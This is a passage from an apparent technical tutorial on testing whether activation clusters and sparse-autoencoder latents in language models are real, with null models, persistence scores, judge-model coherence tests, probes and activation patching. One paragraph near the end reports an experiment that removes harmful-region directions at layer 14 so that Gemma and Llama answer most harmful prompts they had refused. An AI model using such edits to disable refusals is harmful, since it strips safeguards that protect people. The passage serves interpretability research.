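Rumbelow applied a similar test across models. Starting from a region of harmful prompts in Gemma, she took the prompt behind its exemplar, found that prompt's region in Llama, and then found the Gemma region containing the Llama region's exemplar prompt. She returned to the starting region in 25 of 37 cases. When she randomly re-paired the prompts between the models 2,000 times, she returned to an average of 2.89 starting regions per draw, and never more than 11.

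Token identity is the most important null for language models. Osman and colleagues measured the share of an activation's nearest neighbours that came from the same word. This share was close to 1 in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B. In the last layers, it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the datasets with the most different nouns, still far above chance.

To test whether repeated words explain a cluster, the researcher can keep one occurrence of each word and repeat the analysis. The researcher can also cluster the text without the network. Rumbelow grouped prompts by their words and word pairs into 161 clusters, about the same number as in her dictionaries. In this grouping, 27% of harmful prompts were in clusters that contained only harmful prompts, compared with at least 99% when she used activations from the best layers. The words alone therefore don't explain most of the separation.

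### SAEs on untrained networks

An untrained network is a stricter null model than random data because it processes real text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them:

- the model's actual starting weights, before any training
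- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each part of the network
- the same random weights, but with the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a repeated word had a different vector each time

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model write an explanation of each one, then use it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for the trained and randomised networks, while the control scored close to chance.

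The latents differed more than their scores did. In the randomised networks, latents at every layer tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while in the trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider range. A latent that fires on the word *otter* is easy to explain and predict, so it can score as well as one for a more abstract feature.

Random weights can preserve sparse structure in activations. If an activation is a sparse sum of features, $x=Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$. This changes the features' directions but not which features are active or how strongly. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

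Other results are more favourable to SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random models among their smallest models. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and suggest that useful chess concepts may be less sparse than concepts in text. These results are consistent with Heap and colleagues' main claim, which is only that a high average score doesn't show that training produced the features.

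Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by randomising the SAE instead of the network. In their most competitive version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Across their tests, SAEs with such constraints did almost as well as fully trained ones.

| Test | Constrained SAE | Fully trained SAE |
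|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK SAEs recovered 43%. All four types mainly recovered the features that occurred most often.

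These studies measured the quality of latents, not their persistence across dictionary sizes, but both suggest controls for a persistence test. The researcher can repeat the comparison between dictionary sizes on an untrained network, and should start each SAE from a different random initialization. Two dictionaries with the same initialization can match only because their directions stayed close to where they began.

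If a cluster appears in both the trained and the untrained network, that is evidence against the claim that the network learned the category. The cluster may still be real, because even an untrained network may separate *otter* from *Thames*.

### A persistence score and its null distribution

In an invented example, a cluster for animals persists from $K=50$ to $K=140$, a lifetime of 1.5 doublings. To judge whether this is unusual, the researcher runs the same procedure on null data and, in each run, records the longest lifetime of any cluster of similar size.

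Using the longest lifetime in each null dataset corrects for the researcher having many clusters to choose from. If each of 100 arbitrary clusters had an independent 2% chance of lasting 1.5 doublings, 87% of null datasets would contain at least one cluster that lasted that long. Comparing the animals cluster with an average null cluster would make it look much more unusual than it is, especially if the researcher picked it because it lasted.

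If $b$ of $B$ null runs reach the observed lifetime, the usual estimate of how often the null would do this well is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

| Null model (illustrative figures) | Runs | Runs reaching 1.5 doublings | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled coordinates | 199 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Gaussian with the same covariance | 199 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Untrained network | 19 | 14 | 0.75 |

The elongated shape of the cloud is unlikely to explain the animals cluster, because only 5 of the 199 Gaussian datasets have a cluster that lasts as long. But most untrained networks have a cluster that lasts that long. The researcher finds that a few words, such as *dog* and *horse*, make up most of the animals cluster.

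Next, the researcher keeps one occurrence of each word and repeats the whole test. The animals cluster now lasts for 1.0 doubling, and none of the 19 untrained networks has a cluster of similar size that lasts as long, so $p=0.05$. This is the lowest value possible with 19 runs, so more runs would be worthwhile. The repeated words explained part of the cluster's original lifetime, but the remaining lifetime is some evidence that training brought different animal words together.

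## Checking clusters against meaning and model behaviour

Even if the animals cluster recurs, persists and beats every null model, it may not be a concept the model uses. Stability tests only compare groupings of activations with one another, so they don't measure what the members mean or what the model does with them.

A very stable cluster may track a single token rather than a concept, like the separate clusters for *in* in the Qwen tree. It may track position, since the dominant dimensions in some models correlate with how early a token comes in the text. It may also reflect the documents' source. Hawasly and colleagues cite earlier work in which clusters of sentence embeddings separated texts by domain, so a cluster that looks like "medicine" might only reflect one website's house style. Rumbelow had to deal with this problem because her harmful and benign prompts came from different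 datasets.

To check for these explanations, the researcher can use the corrected conditional entropy to measure how well the token, the position or the source predicts membership in the cluster. The researcher can also test new text. If 95% of the medical cluster comes from one website but the cluster represents medicine, medical text from other websites should also fall into it.

A meaningful cluster may have no effect on the output, because a network can carry information that its later layers do not use. The researcher therefore needs to run three more checks at every value of $K$ on the grid: whether a reader can see what the members have in common, whether membership predicts independent labels, and whether changing the activation changes the output.

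### Coherence to a reader

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested whether clusters in the Qwen tree were coherent. In each trial, it saw two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token highlighted in each snippet. One set came from a single cluster, and the other was a decoy with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to pick the real set, so guessing would score 50%. It was right in about 97% of 500 trials, compared with about 79% for an SAE with 65,536 latents.

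The test's author points out that this comparison may be unfair because the 20 best snippets for each cluster or latent were picked from very different numbers of candidates.

| | Qwen tree, 64 clusters | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average candidates per cluster or latent | 161,000 | 39 |
| Share of candidates shown to the judge | 0.01% | About 50% |

The judge therefore saw only the most typical members of each cluster, but many weak examples of each latent. This difference could matter. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the texts that activate single neurons and SAE latents, and the descriptions fitted the strongest quarter of activations much better than the weaker ones. A fairer test would draw 39 random members from each cluster and show the judge the best 20.

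The scores were close to the maximum at 64 clusters and only slightly higher at 2,048. With 500 trials, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between levels could be due to chance. Clusters also have fewer candidates at the finest level, about 5,000 each, which makes the test harder there. Because the scores barely vary with resolution, we can't use them to choose one.

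The judge's score barely varies because the decoys are easy to spot. If we cut a cluster of verbs in half at random, both halves would still look coherent next to a mixture of 20 clusters. A harder test would be to show the judge ten members from each of two neighbouring clusters and ask it to sort new members between them. The judge would score 50% on random halves, so its score should fall towards 50% once the splits become arbitrary.

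Kopf and colleagues sort the texts that activate a neuron into $k$ clusters and write a description of each. With larger $k$, the best description scored higher but the average description scored lower. Some of the rise in the best score would occur by chance, because the best of ten attempts tends to beat the best of five. Reporting the average along with the best is therefore safer.

Kopf and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the sentences between clusters before describing them. The descriptions then scored close to chance. Repeating this control at each resolution would show how much of a coherence score comes from the clusters and how much from a language model's ability to find a theme in unrelated sentences.

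### Predicting labels

Rumbelow ran the concept-detection test from the first section on her own method at five resolutions. The 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", come from a benchmark called AxBench. She used 144 labelled texts to choose each concept's region and 72 new ones to score it. These are the average AUROCs on the new texts:

| Regions | Region means | Exemplars |
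|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

Detection with region means was best at 5,796 regions, but with exemplars 5,796 was the worst of the five sizes and 18,674 the best. The result with region means therefore doesn't establish 5,796 as the network's own resolution. Rumbelow also built only one dictionary at each threshold, so some of the smaller differences may come from the order of the text.

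The best number of regions depends partly on how specific the benchmark's concepts are. AxBench takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, which tend to be fairly specific. A benchmark with broad topics such as "sport" might well favour fewer regions.

The scores also need a baseline that doesn't use the network. A classifier trained on word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the same benchmark, almost matching the best dictionary. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from the labelled texts, whereas Rumbelow used the labels only to choose a region. Still, most of these concepts are detectable from the words, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that a region captures anything more abstract.

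Rumbelow's second test measured how much information the regions retain together. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of its inputs. For each text, she gave one probe the share of tokens that fell in each region, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe given the average raw activation. The labels included professions, sentiment, news topics and programming languages.

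| Regions | Accuracy as a share of the full probe's |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

These percentages overstate how well the regions perform, because they include accuracy that guessing would also achieve. The full probe scored 0.959, and the probe on 203 regions scored 0.786. If guessing would score 0.5, the full probe improves on guessing by 0.459 and the probe on 203 regions improves on it by 0.286, which is 62% as much. For 20,295 regions, the same calculation gives about 80%.

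We should expect the probe's accuracy to rise with the number of regions. If each coarse region is made up of whole finer ones, the probe can add up the shares of the finer regions to recover the coarse ones, so it loses no information. Only overfitting, where the probe learns chance patterns in its training texts, would lower the accuracy. Rumbelow's partitions don't nest exactly, but the argument still roughly applies, so rising accuracy isn't evidence that the finer regions are real.

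A researcher can test a single split by checking whether the finer clusters predict a label within the coarser one. If "animals" splits into land and sea animals, the label "lives in water" should be easier to predict from the two new clusters than from two random halves of the old one. Both divisions have two groups, so any improvement in prediction can't come from having more clusters.

### Replacing activations with centroids

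Neither a coherent theme nor a good prediction shows that the model uses a cluster. For that, the researcher has to intervene. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one of its activations with another vector, and lets the model continue. In the Qwen experiment, the replacement had the direction of a cluster's centroid $c$ but kept the original activation's distance from the overall mean $\mu$:

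$$a'=\mu+\|a-\mu\|\,\frac{c}{\|c\|}.$$

The patch applied to the last token of the prompt, at layer 20. There are two published examples:

- **A package name:** The prompt ended in "import java", and the model normally continued with the name of a Java library. The patch used the centroid of a cluster for the token *org* in similar lines of code, and the model continued with libraries whose names begin with *org*.
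- **A full stop:** The prompt broke off after the word "was". With the centroid of a cluster for full stops at the end of a sentence, the model continued with a capital letter, as if it were starting a new sentence.

In both cases, patching in the centroid changed the model's continuation in the expected way. This is evidence that a mean of many activations can stand in for one of them. But both clusters consist mostly of one token, so the patch may do little more than replace the last token of the prompt with a different one. Patching in the centroid of a cluster with many different words, such as names of animals, would be more informative.

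Two examples also can't show how often the method works, or whether another vector would have had the same effect. Both clusters came from the finest level of the tree, which has 2,048 clusters. If the centroid of the parent cluster had produced the same continuation, the final split would have made no difference to the output.

A systematic version would replace many held-out activations with the centroids of their own clusters and measure the average change in the model's predictions. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Writing $D_K$ for its average with $K$ clusters and $D_1$ for its average when the overall mean replaces every activation, the share of the model's behaviour that survives is

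$$1-\frac{D_K}{D_1}.$$

This share will usually rise with $K$, because the centroids get closer to the activations they replace. A suitable baseline is to find $K$ centroids in Gaussian data with the same covariance, assign the real activations to them, and repeat the patching. Only the difference between the two results is evidence for the real clusters.

Rumbelow ran a related test with 203 regions, replacing each activation with the mean direction of its nearest region, scaled to fit. The result was 0.54 on a scale where 1 means the model's predictions don't change. She also tested whether the regions could be used to change one fact about an entity without changing others. The score for changing the chosen fact was only 0.06 out of 1, so regions this coarse work poorly for precise edits.

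The regions worked much better for a broad behaviour. Rumbelow removed the part of each activation that lay along the means of the regions containing only harmful prompts, and added the average position of the benign regions in its place. At layer 14, this raised the share of 32 harmful prompts that the model answered from 0 to 88% in Gemma and 91% in Llama. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect in either model.

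This edit had much less effect at the layers that separated harmful from benign prompts most cleanly, where only 22% of the harmful prompts got an answer in Gemma and 16% in Llama. Even nearly perfect separation therefore does not reliably predict what an edit will do. The edit used all the harmful regions together at one threshold, so the result does not show whether any single region, or the choice of resolution, mattered.

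### Regions where output barely changes

Patching tests the centre of a cluster. The boundary needs a separate test, because a model might respond to a category without changing its behaviour where K-means happened to place the boundary. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces a suitable method but does not apply it to clusters.

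They took the activations $A$ and $B$ from the last tokens of two prompts, after the model's first layer, and moved from one to the other in small steps. If $F(x)$ is the activation after the last layer when $x$ replaces the original activation in the first prompt, the change in output is

$$d(\alpha)=\big\|F(A)-F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\|,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. For the endings "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first pair lies in two *stable regions*, within which the output barely changes, and that the second pair probably lies in one.

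They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models showed no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. This fits the idea that training divides the space into regions. The link to meaning is less certain because the evidence is mainly a few pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

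Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for several other model families but name Gemma as an exception. This exception matters here because Rumbelow built most of her dictionaries on Gemma. Her later result on refusal is also a reason to repeat the test at several layers, since the same kind of edit worked well at one layer and poorly at another.

To apply the method to K-means, choose $A$ and $B$ from neighbouring clusters with centroids $c_A$ and $c_B$, and compute

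$$g(x)=\|x-c_B\|^2-\|x-c_A\|^2.$$

This is positive on $A$'s side of the boundary and negative on $B$'s side, and it changes at a constant rate along the line. The path therefore crosses the boundary at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{g(A)}{g(A)-g(B)}.$$

For example, if $g(A)=6$ and $g(B)=-4$, the crossing is at $\alpha^*=0.6$. If the output jumps close to the crossing for most pairs, the boundary matches a change in the model's behaviour. If the jump usually comes at 0.3, or there is no jump, the boundary is probably a product of the clustering. Changing $K$ will move an arbitrary boundary but not the jump.

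Paths that pass through a third cluster should be left out. Points along a path may also be unlike the activations the model normally produces, so it is worth checking whether real activations near the boundary behave the same way.

### Agreement with human categories

Another common check is to compare clusters with categories that people use. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items, such as *robin* and *chair*, from classic psychology experiments that sorted them into 34 categories. They ran K-means on the activations of more than 40 models, with $K$ equal to the number of human categories. At each model's best layer, the average AMI with the human categories was about 0.55, well above chance, and hardly varied with the random seed.

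This shows that the activations contain a good deal of information about the human categories, but not that the model divides the items into that many groups, because the researchers set $K$ to the number of human categories. An AMI of 0.55 is also hard to interpret at a single $K$, because even a perfect refinement can score about that low. Tracking each category over a range of $K$ would show whether it splits cleanly.

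This level of agreement may not require training a large language model. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector based on the words around it, did about as well as the best layers of many modern models. As with Elman's network, the categories may come largely from the statistics of the text.

The structure inside the categories matched human judgments less well. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether typical items were closer to the category's name. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. A cluster can therefore match a human category while its centre is far from the item people consider most typical.

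Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, went further by varying $K$ from 2 to 35. They used 36,308 Reddit comments with 28 labels, 27 for emotions and one for neutral, which also form seven broader families and four kinds of sentiment. They asked seven models to identify the emotion in each comment and clustered the activations at the end of the prompt. The results gave very different impressions of how finely the models divide emotions:

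| Measure | Result across the seven models |
|---|---|
| *Silhouette*, which rewards compact clusters that are far apart | Highest at $K=2$ in every model |
| Clusters needed for 95% of the best AMI with 4 sentiments | 2 to 4 |
| The same for 7 families | 3 to 6 |
| The same for 28 labels | 13 to 17 |
| Linear probe for the 28 labels (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.36 to 0.40 |

The two clusters at $K=2$ mostly separated positive from negative comments. But the probes could still recover much of the finer information, so two clusters don't imply that the models represent only two kinds of emotion. Part of the pattern in the middle rows would appear in any data, because AMI penalises clusters that are finer than the labels. A long cloud without groups might also favour $K=2$, which could be tested with a Gaussian null model.

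Iyer and colleagues also found that related emotions, such as fear and nervousness, shared clusters more often than unrelated ones. The effect held for nearby values of $K$ and for different random starts but was weaker with average linkage. They state that neither clustering nor probing shows whether a model uses these distinctions when it writes.

A correlation with a label also doesn't show what a cluster is about. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that clusters of token embeddings differed in attributes such as how taboo their words were. The paper takes this as evidence that the embeddings encode meaning, but doesn't claim that the attributes define the clusters. For example, a cluster of insults and a cluster of medical terms for body parts would both score high on taboo.

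### A decision table

The table below combines these checks with the stability tests. The researcher should set the pass mark for each check in advance, then use the first row that matches the results. A dash means the result doesn't affect the decision.

| Recurs | Persists | Beats the null models | Coherent and predictive | Affects output | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | – | No reliable cluster, though the runs may share a few alternative groupings |
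| Yes | No | – | Yes | Yes | A property the model uses, but without a fixed boundary |
| Yes | No | – | – | – | A division that depends on the resolution |
| Yes | Yes | No | – | – | Stable structure that the null model can explain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | A stable group with no known meaning |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A category in the activations, with no evidence yet that the model uses it |
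| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A concept the model uses on the prompts tested |

The last two checks should hold at every resolution where a cluster persists. If the output changes only at $K=200$, the claim should cover only $K=200$. If the output does not change, the model might still use the category at another layer or on other prompts.

Here are invented results for three clusters on a grid from $K=25$ to $K=200$. In the sorting test, a judge sorts new members between the cluster and its nearest neighbour. The last two rows give the share of prompts on which a patch changed the output as predicted.

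| Check | Medical questions | Opening words | Formal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard overlap between runs | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Persistence | $K=70$ to 200 | $K=25$ to 200 | $K=25$ to 35, then crossings |
| Strictest null model | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.60$ (untrained network) | $p=0.45$ (Gaussian) |
| Sorting test | 91% | 54% | 68% |
| AUROC for the label on text from new sources | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
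| Patch with the cluster's centroid | 62% | 3% | 55% |
| Patch with a random direction | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The medical cluster passes every check, so the last row of the decision table applies. The researcher can report it as a concept the model uses on these prompts, at resolutions from $K=70$ to at least $K=200$, and can reasonably build a monitor from its centroid.

The cluster of opening words is the most stable of the three, but untrained networks often produce an equally stable one. The opening words have little in common except that they come near the start of a text, and patching in the cluster's centroid changes the model's behaviour no more than patching in a random direction. The cluster is probably based on position, so the researcher should not label it as a concept.

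The formal cluster recurs, but its boundary moves once $K$ exceeds 35, and new members near that boundary are fairly hard for the judge to sort. Yet the label is easy to predict and the patch often makes the model's answers more formal, so the second row applies. The model seems to represent formality as a continuous scale. A monitor should therefore measure an activation's position on that scale, with a threshold chosen on labelled examples, instead of checking whether the activation belongs to the cluster.
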